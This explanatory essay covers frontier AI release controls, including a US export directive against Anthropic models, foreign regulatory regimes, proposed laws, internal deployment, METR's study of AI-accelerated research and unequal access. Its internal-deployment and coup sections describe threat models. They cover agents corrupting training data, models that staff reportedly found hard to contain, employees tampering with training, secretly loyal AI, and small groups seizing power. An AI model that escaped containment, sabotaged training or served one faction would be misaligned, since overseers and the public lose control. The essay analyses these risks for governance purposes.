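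A legal technology company sued over the directive on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, so the legal question may stay open until the government imposes a similar one. A challenge would also be difficult, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review. Companies can still argue that an agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

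Just Security argued that an executive order could not lawfully create a general licensing system unless an existing statute authorized it or Congress passed a new law. The Supreme Court expects Congress to be clear when it gives an agency power over matters of great economic and political importance, and the power to approve every major AI model would probably qualify. Since 2024, judges also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

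### Free speech

The First Amendment makes it especially hard for the US government to require people to get permission before publishing. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to share an encryption program, and the State Department refused him a licence. As Lawfare recounts, a district court held that source code written in a human-readable language is speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional.

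Model weights may have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an expression of ideas. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's outputs are often not communications from any human to another. For example, ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees. Another Lawfare essay argues the opposite, that language models consist of expressive material and deserve the strongest protection.

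The case for protection seems stronger for a company that publishes weights than for one that rents out a model to write accounting software. But hosted models also answer political questions. A president could demand that a model avoid certain criticism before allowing its release, and a secret process would make the demand hard to discover.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests building free-speech protections into any licensing system for model weights, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision, quick review by a judge, and proof from the censor that the film was unprotected. An AI licensing law with the same features would be more likely to survive in court, and it would be fairer to developers in either case.

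### Europe, China and Britain

The European Union can restrict a general-purpose model without proving that somebody used it for a forbidden purpose. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its provider can contest this. The provider must assess the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can test the model and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

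The Commission must give its reasons and normally has to allow the company at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases, and the company can go to the EU's courts. These are much better protections than Anthropic had in June. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so a dangerous model could be in use for weeks before the Commission finished an evaluation. The American 30-day review happens earlier, when a delay can still prevent harm.

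China comes closest to a licensing system. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The authorities publish lists of registered services, so the system is more open than the American framework about who has been approved. But one of its main purposes is political censorship, and a company has little chance of defeating the regulator in an independent court. The system is also aimed at services inside China, and registration did not stop Moonshot from offering the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro to the rest of the world.

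Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop the spread of AI, but that the United States could regulate it at home, as China and European countries do, without stifling competition. The progress of Chinese developers somewhat supports their argument, but it doesn't show how much a security review would burden American companies, because China's assessments were not designed to test for Mythos-level hacking.

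Britain has proposed international principles before writing its own law. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. A compact could help governments agree on what to test, but it would not by itself let Britain withdraw a model.

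Britain's more immediate influence comes from its AI Security Institute, which tests models with their developers' consent. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the secret American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain could lose the chance to test American models before release.

### What should a law contain?

Anthropic and many of the administration's critics agree that the government sometimes needs the power to stop a release, but they want Congress to define that power. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the current process is voluntary in name only and open to abuse. For example, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a competitor of a company in which the president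 had invested. The think tank has no evidence that either has happened, but under the current rules outsiders might never find out if it had.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that security reviews are reasonable and proposes standards for judging them. The table applies four of the most important standards to the American framework, the EU's system and three proposals.

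| System or proposal | Clear criteria | Time limit | Disclosure | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified | 30 days for government access, none for the partner stage | None required | No right to sue under the order |
| EU AI Act | A public computing threshold, with other grounds for designation | Usually at least ten working days for the company to respond | Reasons given to the company | EU courts |
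| De Mooy | Published categories of dangerous ability | A fixed maximum, then release by default | Annual statistics and prompt notice of restrictions | Another government authority |
| Center for American Progress | Requirements set by Congress | Restrictions must be temporary | Mandatory | Courts, and possibly Congress |
| Amodei | Unacceptable risk, in light of outside tests | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days between much stronger models | Mandatory risk assessments | Protection against arbitrary decisions |

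Anthropic's Dario Amodei developed his proposal in two essays. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that in June he called for mandatory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He wanted the government to have the power to block models that posed unacceptable risks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and the waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

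His plan requires independent evidence before the decision, which the June directive did not. A fixed wait is also easier to plan around than an open-ended review. But a law would still have to define "unacceptable" and "much stronger", and a promise to prevent favouritism means little unless somebody outside the administration can overturn a decision. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company would benefit from rules its rivals couldn't afford to follow. Amodei's company could pay for evaluators more easily than a start-up could. Congress could reduce this problem by exempting small developers.

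The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, one of several bills that deal with parts of the problem, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests. Its threshold is $10^{26}$ training operations, ten times the EU's. This criterion is clear because a developer can calculate the number before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger because better methods can produce the same ability with less computing. De Mooy therefore recommends using computing only as a first screen. Audits would give the public more information than the present framework does, but they would not replace deadlines and an appeal when officials want to stop a release.

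The AI Incident Reporting Act would improve disclosure by requiring the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. But these reports would come after something has gone wrong, so they can't replace criteria or a time limit for decisions about release.

The AI Kill Switch Act would force companies to build a way to shut their systems down, according to the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), which opposes the bill. Anthropic showed in June that it could already turn off a hosted model within hours. Deciding when it should have to was harder, and a technical switch doesn't settle what criteria should apply, how long a company has to comply or how it can appeal.

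OpenAI has proposed a federal system in which Congress would turn the main requirements of several state laws into national rules, override state law and make CAISI the government's leading evaluator (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). A single set of national rules would give developers clearer criteria than a collection of state laws. A stronger CAISI would improve disclosure only if it could publish its findings again, and testing alone would not set a deadline or provide an appeal.

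Other critics object to licensing itself. The James Madison Institute argues that future administrations would turn even a well-designed approval process into a political weapon. It would rather have companies share new models with CAISI voluntarily a few weeks before release. Voluntary sharing keeps the government from blocking a model over a political grudge, but it leaves the release decision to a developer that may be falling behind its rivals.

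Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. A regulator could then examine how a company tests and protects all its models without approving each one. This would handle gradual improvements well, since nobody would have to decide which update counts as a new model. It would be less useful when a company was about to release a dangerous model, unless the regulator could also order the company to wait.

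In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for a standard evaluation process with remedies that fit the problem. Such a process could separate ordinary reviews from emergencies. Before a release, the government would have a fixed period to test the model, and the company could then release it unless officials gave written reasons for a restriction. In an emergency after release, officials could order a restriction within hours, but only on the dangerous function, and the order would expire after perhaps two weeks unless a judge renewed it.

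Under that arrangement, Commerce could have told Anthropic on 12 June to block the kind of request described in Amazon's report while leaving the rest of Fable 5 available. A judge with access to any classified evidence would then have considered Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. The government would have had to explain why a task that Claude Haiku 4.5 could do justified a restriction on Fable 5.

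## Is a model safe if only its developer uses it?

The June directive was unusual in covering Anthropic's own foreign staff as well as its customers. When a company or a government holds a model back, the developer can normally keep using it. This is called internal deployment, and it often starts long before any customer gets access. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023.

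Withholding a model prevents a great deal of misuse by outsiders. Criminals can't ask it for exploits, strangers can't look for jailbreaks, and rivals can't copy its abilities through distillation. But METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. That April, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gave the first full account of the problem.

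### What withholding a model doesn't prevent

A customer's agent can usually change only that customer's systems, but the same agent inside an AI company may be able to read secret code, edit the software that trains the next model and start training runs. If it corrupts a training dataset, the damage could reach every model built from that data. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that staff also often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Unreleased OpenAI models caused the July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face.

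Stix and colleagues expected companies to be less careful with models for their own use. Safeguards often make a model less capable, and a failure that no customer sees does less harm to a company's reputation. Their view was largely informed guesswork, as they acknowledged, because companies had published very little about how they used models internally.

Thieves can also steal the weights of a model that no customer has ever used. Such a model can sit on fewer machines, which makes it easier to guard, but a stolen copy is worth more if nobody outside the company has anything like it. An intruder could also secretly run jobs on the company's computers without stealing the weights.

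Employees can misuse a model too. If staff can rewrite its system instructions, one of them could tell it to act in that employee's interest. Stix and colleagues cite xAI's Grok 3, which had instructions to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. People noticed because Grok was a public product. Inside a company, an employee could go further and tamper with the training of the next model so that it and its successors kept serving that person's interests.

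Stix and colleagues recommend giving staff different levels of access according to what they need. This makes a rogue user less likely but leaves fewer colleagues to notice what the remaining users are doing. If only the chief executive and a few others can use the strongest model, their exclusive access also gives them power.

Finally, internal use can speed up AI development without outsiders seeing it. A company can use its best model to write code and run experiments for the next one, which then helps to build the one after that. Stix and colleagues argued that a company in this position might choose to sell less, since rivals could use the models it sells to catch up. The public would then learn about progress only when the company chose to reveal it.

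### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

Anthropic let METR study this question from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. On 5 November they published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprising if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

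Most of the published evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

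METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Suppose AI speeds up half of a project 12-fold, while the other half consists of waiting for experiments to run. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

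$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.8$$

The employees could therefore be right about their own work without contradicting METR's estimate for the company.

The strongest objection in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs tend to produce a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The speed-up also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with those of other companies, so Anthropic may have been partly catching up. The index covers only tasks that are easy to grade, so it doesn't show whether messier research has sped up as much.

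The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores were the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. METR had given Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can therefore criticise the published scores, but they have to trust METR about the rest.

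Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, because an explanation of how to speed up AI research would probably speed it up elsewhere. But it doesn't rule out showing the full report to officials in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for this information.

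METR takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies let it use their models for free. It has also criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR later found that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

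The August report matters because Anthropic's own policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers, but the measurements are far too uncertain to distinguish that from 2. In November Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. By that point it had planned to have much stronger protection against theft and to monitor everything in its own AI development. 80,000 Hours reported that Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

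### Which rules cover internal use?

Anthropic invited METR in but could have refused it access. The table shows what companies must report under laws, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and their own policies. Its first three rows follow Kwon and Casper's January 2026 analysis.

| Rules | Trigger | What the company must report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A large developer assesses catastrophic risks from its internal use of a frontier model | Summaries of the assessments, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
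| New York's RAISE Act | Almost the same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Quarterly summaries; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | A company that signed the code has a model with systemic risk that falls under the AI Act | A general safety framework and serious incidents; a detailed report on each model placed on the market | The EU's AI Office |
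| Anthropic's policy | AI fits two years of progress into one | Risk reports that cover automated research | The public, with some material withheld |
| OpenAI's framework | A model reaches the Critical threshold, including for AI research | Whether the safeguards are good enough to continue | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |

The two state laws deal with internal use most directly. Both require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess these risks, and to review their assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". A company could start with a few engineers, add a team each week and never reach an obvious point at which the review is due. California also requires the framework to cover the security of unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California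 Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

The regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results and can't independently verify them. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a developer in California can replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing. Even the standard interval is long for a model that changes daily. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed, each quarterly summary covers as much progress as about six months did before. The public doesn't see these summaries, because developers submit them in confidence.

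New York requires large developers to register and to renew their registration every two years, so the state at least knows which companies to ask. California doesn't require registration, but it protects whistleblowers and makes large developers offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The protection applies to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who works on something else and notices a danger may not qualify.

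The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper interpret as including internal deployment. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but this exemption shouldn't cover a model that helps to develop commercial products. The code requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life. They must repeat the assessment when they add tools or computing power that materially change what the model can do, but they judge for themselves which changes are material.

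Companies must give the EU a detailed report only for models placed on the market. Under an introductory passage in the EU's AI Act, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system in service. That would include most internal models, since staff normally connect them to tools and company software. This reading was still untested in January. If it is wrong, the AI Office would receive a company's general procedures and notice of serious incidents, but no description of what its unreleased models can do.

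The company policies can be more specific than the laws, as Anthropic's threshold shows, but they are voluntary. Other dangerous industries don't rely on this much trust. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps inspectors at power plants with live access to monitoring data. Stix and colleagues want AI companies to give selected government agencies a description of a model's abilities and safeguards before staff start using the model. Officials would then know what to ask about, and the company wouldn't have to publish details that its rivals could copy.

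### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to use future frontier models only internally or to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

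OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI had announced on 18 November that it had paused some training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. It said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

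Axios spoke to more than two dozen people, so the story is unlikely to reflect one employee's grudge. But all of them were anonymous, so readers can't tell how many worked directly with the models, how many had left the companies, or how typical their views were. METR's work supports the claim that Anthropic has unreleased models stronger than its public ones, but it doesn't confirm that those models are as hard to control as the sources claimed. After the story appeared, Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Testimony under oath would be much easier to evaluate than anonymous quotations.

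### Keep it inside, sell part of it, or don't train it

Keeping a model inside the company works well if the main worry is what outsiders would do with it. It also gives the company time to build safeguards, as Anthropic did between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. But the employees told Axios that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. If that is true, restricting a model to internal use keeps it where people had trouble containing it, possibly with more permissions and fewer safeguards than a customer's version would have.

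Secrecy also removes outside pressure to fix faults. When a model is public, users, journalists and competitors find faults, and the company has a reason to fix them. For example, public criticism led Anthropic to make its hidden safeguard in Fable 5 visible. Nobody outside the company could have objected to a similar restriction on an internal model.

This argument supports outside scrutiny more than release. Customers test the version they can buy, so they learn little about a helpful-only version that can start training runs. They may also discover a dangerous ability only when somebody uses it. METR learned more about the speed of Anthropic's research in 11 weeks than millions of Claude users could have, and Anthropic didn't have to release any of the three internal models. The weakness of such scrutiny is that the company decides which outsiders get access and what they may publish.

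Companies could instead sell narrow products built on a model they keep to themselves. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes proposals to offer access through business, science and mathematics applications. Mathematics suits this approach particularly well because mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that helped produce it. They can do this with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician produced using an unreleased version of Claude. Software is a harder case because a customer may not notice a subtle flaw in ten thousand lines of code.

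Narrow products, such as Anthropic's code scanner, let the public share some of the benefits and make misuse harder. They do nothing about theft, rogue employees or faster research, because the complete model still runs inside the company. Income from these products could also pay for training the next model.

Not training a model avoids all of its risks, including theft, but it also gives up the most. Nobody gets the cures or proofs the model might have produced, and safety researchers can't study it. If one company stops, its competitors may continue, which is Anthropic's usual argument against pausing by itself. Stopping also does nothing about models that already exist. If Anthropic halted all new training tomorrow, its staff could still use three unreleased models for research.

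A company can also delay training, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they have done. Amodei has proposed waiting before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would turn such delays into a rule. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that the leading companies agree in advance on a level of ability beyond which they would need further safety assurances to continue. Either plan would make companies less afraid of losing to a less careful rival, but each company would need to know that the others were complying. The companies' own quarterly summaries couldn't establish that, so evaluators would need continuing access to internal models and training records.

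## Who loses when access is restricted?

When a company keeps its best model to itself, only outsiders have to do without it. Restrictions aimed at criminals and hostile states also affect security start-ups, volunteer programmers, academics and allied governments. How much they lose depends mainly on how long they have to wait for access and how good the next-best model they can use is.

### Small firms and volunteers

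In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms used to compete mostly on staff, data and infrastructure. Now they also depend on whether Anthropic or OpenAI lets them use its least restricted models. If Anthropic gives a firm's rival access first, the rival may find flaws that the firm can't and win its customers. Axios described this as something to watch for and named no firm that had lost business this way.

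Large companies are better placed to lobby. When the US government restored some organisations' access to Mythos 5 that month, more than 100 were expected to benefit, many of them in the Fortune 500 (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*). The administration had not explained how it was choosing them.

Suppliers of operational technology, which runs machinery such as pumps and power lines, were also unhappy. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported that these suppliers had pressed for access because the first group of partners was mostly large technology and finance firms. Anthropic added power and water organisations in June, but mostly ones where an attack could affect over 100 million people, a standard that a small town's water company could not meet.

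A former official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, argued in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that Project Glasswing left small water utilities, rural electric cooperatives and regional hospitals "entirely unserved". Many of them have no security team that could run a tool like Mythos, so access would help them little. They would gain more if the companies that make their equipment checked it with Mythos. Leaving out those companies therefore probably did more harm than leaving out the utilities and hospitals themselves.

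A volunteer project could wait weeks for access even after being offered it. The Linux Foundation's security project offered Mythos to Daniel Stenberg, whose program curl runs in over twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he describes signing the contract and then waiting for weeks. Eventually somebody who already had the model scanned curl for him. The scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity. It also described about twenty ordinary bugs.

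Stenberg didn't much mind, since he had no time to experiment with the model himself. But other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, leaving less to find. Mozilla's tenfold increase with the same model suggests that a less thoroughly checked project could lose more by waiting.

Firms without access also looked for substitutes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Model Fight Spurs Industry to Hedge AI Defensive Bets* (2026) reported that some were trying agents, open-source models or more expensive frontier models. Google and Amazon had begun selling rival security products within weeks of Anthropic and OpenAI.

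### Countries outside the first circle

All eleven of Glasswing's launch partners were headquartered in the United States. In late April, when only some American banks had Mythos, Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, said that European banks needed it to protect themselves, according to Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026).

The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to its Mythos model from about 50 organisations to 120, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Officials worried about misuse. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the service for federal agencies, a concern unrelated to whether the new users were trustworthy. Anthropic later told the European Commission that it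 needed US permission to share the model, Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reported.

TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, named 14 of the countries in the June expansion, including France, India and Japan. All 14 were friendly to the United States, and none was in Africa or Latin America.

Even a close ally could wait months for access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission calling for ENISA to get access. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members that month, reportedly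 because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

The US export directive caused part of the three-month delay in access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept the preview version while ENISA lost access. Talks over the scope of ENISA's access also took months. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, the agency is allowed to use the model only for defence and doesn't have the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly doesn't have that version either.

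ENISA therefore lost a summer of testing. In July the European Central Bank told large euro-area banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with threats from Mythos-class models (Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026)). Banks without such a model also couldn't use one to simulate the attacks they had to plan for.

European researchers disagreed about what to do next. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said Europe needed its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete and should instead secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. A contract alone would not have helped in June, because the export directive bound Anthropic whatever it had promised its customers. Building models would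 take much longer, and Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity needed.

Many countries can build more cheaply on open-weight models. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a Chinese family of open models. She expects restrictions on American models to encourage more of this. If she is right, some users whom an American supplier could have monitored will move to models that nobody can monitor.

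### Companies with the wrong owners

Anthropic has also excluded customers because of who owns them. Its terms already barred use in China and some other places, but companies there could get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled from those places through ownership, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, though only the ownership test was new.

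Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore company that makes software for teaching maths. The Singapore company loses access to Claude even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. If the Beijing company instead owned 60% of a holding company that owned 60% of the software maker, its indirect stake would be only 36%. The ban would probably still apply, because the Beijing company would control both companies, but the announcement includes no method for counting indirect stakes.

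Anthropic says that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever their managers want, and it fears that these companies would copy Claude through distillation. Both concerns are reasonable, and a supplier can check ownership more easily than purpose. But ownership is a crude measure of danger, because the rule excludes the maths company and may miss a front company with hidden owners. The announcement also gives honest companies no way to show that they pose little risk. They can switch to Kimi or another open model, so they probably lose a few months of progress in AI, plus the cost of rebuilding their products.

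### Researchers and people with little money

The June shutdown also affected academics. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reported that it severely disrupted European science because many institutions had built the two models into their research. France's research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned that it threatened progress in mathematics and other advanced sciences. The immediate damage was probably smaller than this suggests, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and the directive didn't cover Anthropic's older models. The loss of confidence is more lasting, since a laboratory planning a three-year project around a hosted model now knows that the model could disappear overnight.

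Hurel reports that some independent safety researchers with special access don't understand what kind of access they have or how much freedom it allows. A researcher who doesn't know which safeguards are on can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it.

Price can exclude people even when no one refuses them access, though there is little evidence about ordinary users. Most popular models offer some free use, so the problem mainly affects people who need to use them a lot. Curl's source code contains about 660,000 words, or perhaps 2 million tokens. At Mythos Preview's price of $25 per million input tokens, reading it once would cost about $50, and an agent that read it 100 times would cost $5,000 for input alone. A volunteer would find that much harder to afford than a bank would. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, as Epoch AI's average suggests, the same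 work would cost about $385, so people who are priced out may often be able to afford it later.

### Why permission is not enough

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it accessible. It groups the practical obstacles into three categories: resourcing (computing power and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill needed to run or adapt a model) and utility (what a person can get out of the model, including whether it works in their language).

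Published weights show the difference clearly, because a large model needs many expensive chips. The number of chips $n$ depends on the size of the weights $W$ and the memory of each chip $m$. Solaiman and colleagues add about 20% for the memory a model needs while it runs:

$$n \approx \frac{1.2\,W}{m}$$

The first three rows of the table come from their paper. The last two apply the formula to Kimi K3.1 Pro, using the paper's early-2025 figures for Nvidia's H200 chip (141 gigabytes and $32,000).

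| Model | Chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, compressed | 8 H100 | $200,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, full precision and longest inputs | 12 H100 | $300,000 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 8 H200 | $256,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, heavily compressed | About 12 H200 | About $384,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, uncompressed | About 48 H200 | About $1.5 million |

A university department that is legally free to do anything it likes with Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be unable to run it because it can't afford the servers, electricity and staff.

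Hosting solves much of this problem. In early 2025, processing 100 million input tokens on a hosted model cost about $300 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at most $27 with DeepSeek v3. For someone with a small budget, a closed model with a cheap interface can be more accessible than an open one they would have to run themselves. Publishing weights can still help that person, because several companies can host the same model and compete on price.

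Language is a separate obstacle. The documentation for Llama 3.1 listed eight supported languages, and Swahili was not among them. A clinic in Tanzania could have had the weights, the chips and an engineer but still lacked a model its patients could rely on. DeepSeek v3's much longer list included Swahili, though a supplier's list doesn't show how well a model works in each language.

Each of these improvements also helps some criminals. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a simple interface helps attackers who lack technical skills, and that better coverage of a language brings in attackers who speak it, sometimes in regions with little monitoring. People can misuse free computing credits too.

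### Could exclusive access give a few people too much power?

Restricting access could also harm people who never wanted to use the model. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize control of a country. Part of their argument concerns exclusive access, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to take power illegally needs help from many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers. Those people can refuse, leak the plan or resist.
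2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do much of their work, so the plotters would need fewer people.
3. If only a few leaders control the strongest systems, they can use them for strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, while their opponents have nothing comparable.
4. Courts, legislators and journalists then find it harder to notice the plan and stop it, because fewer insiders can warn them and their own tools are weaker.

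A plot that needs more people is more likely to be exposed. If each participant independently had a 1% chance of exposing the plan, a plot that needed 500 people would almost certainly be exposed, while one that needed 20 would have an 18% chance of exposure.

The argument that restricting access could help a small group seize power depends on how far ahead the leading systems are and how much they can do without people. Open models trail closed ones by months, which leaves little time to turn an advantage into lasting control. Models that companies use only internally could create a longer lead. Taking over a country would also require physical force, which will depend on soldiers until machines can do their job.

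Davidson and colleagues also worry about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, openly or secretly. Wider access would allow more outside testing, which might uncover a secret loyalty but would not by itself remove it.

One objection to wide access is that it would arm more attackers. If a model can help one person shut down a power grid, giving it to millions of people makes such an attack more likely, even if nearly all of them are honest. The objection is strong against publishing the model's weights but much weaker against sharing the model with several independent institutions. Davidson and colleagues favour that kind of sharing, which could mean hosted access for a legislature, the courts and outside auditors. Letting two hundred companies scan their own code, by contrast, would do little to check a government's power.

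Another reply is that a few accountable suppliers are easier to oversee than thousands of people with their own copies of a model. Regulators can inspect three companies, and those companies can monitor requests and block users. But a few suppliers are also easier for a government to control. Hurel warns that companies without shared standards have to negotiate with Washington one at a time, which leaves each more exposed to pressure. Having few suppliers therefore makes it easier to stop abuse by customers, but it protects against abuse by the suppliers or the government only if courts and legislators can see what those suppliers and the government are doing and overrule them.

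### What could reduce the losses?

Published criteria, such as Anthropic's list of the evidence it accepts from security firms, are the easiest remedy to introduce. They can still be unfair, as they would be to the small water company. Hurel accepts that formal standards take a long time, and suggests agreeing first on what triggers a review and what an organisation must do to count as trusted.

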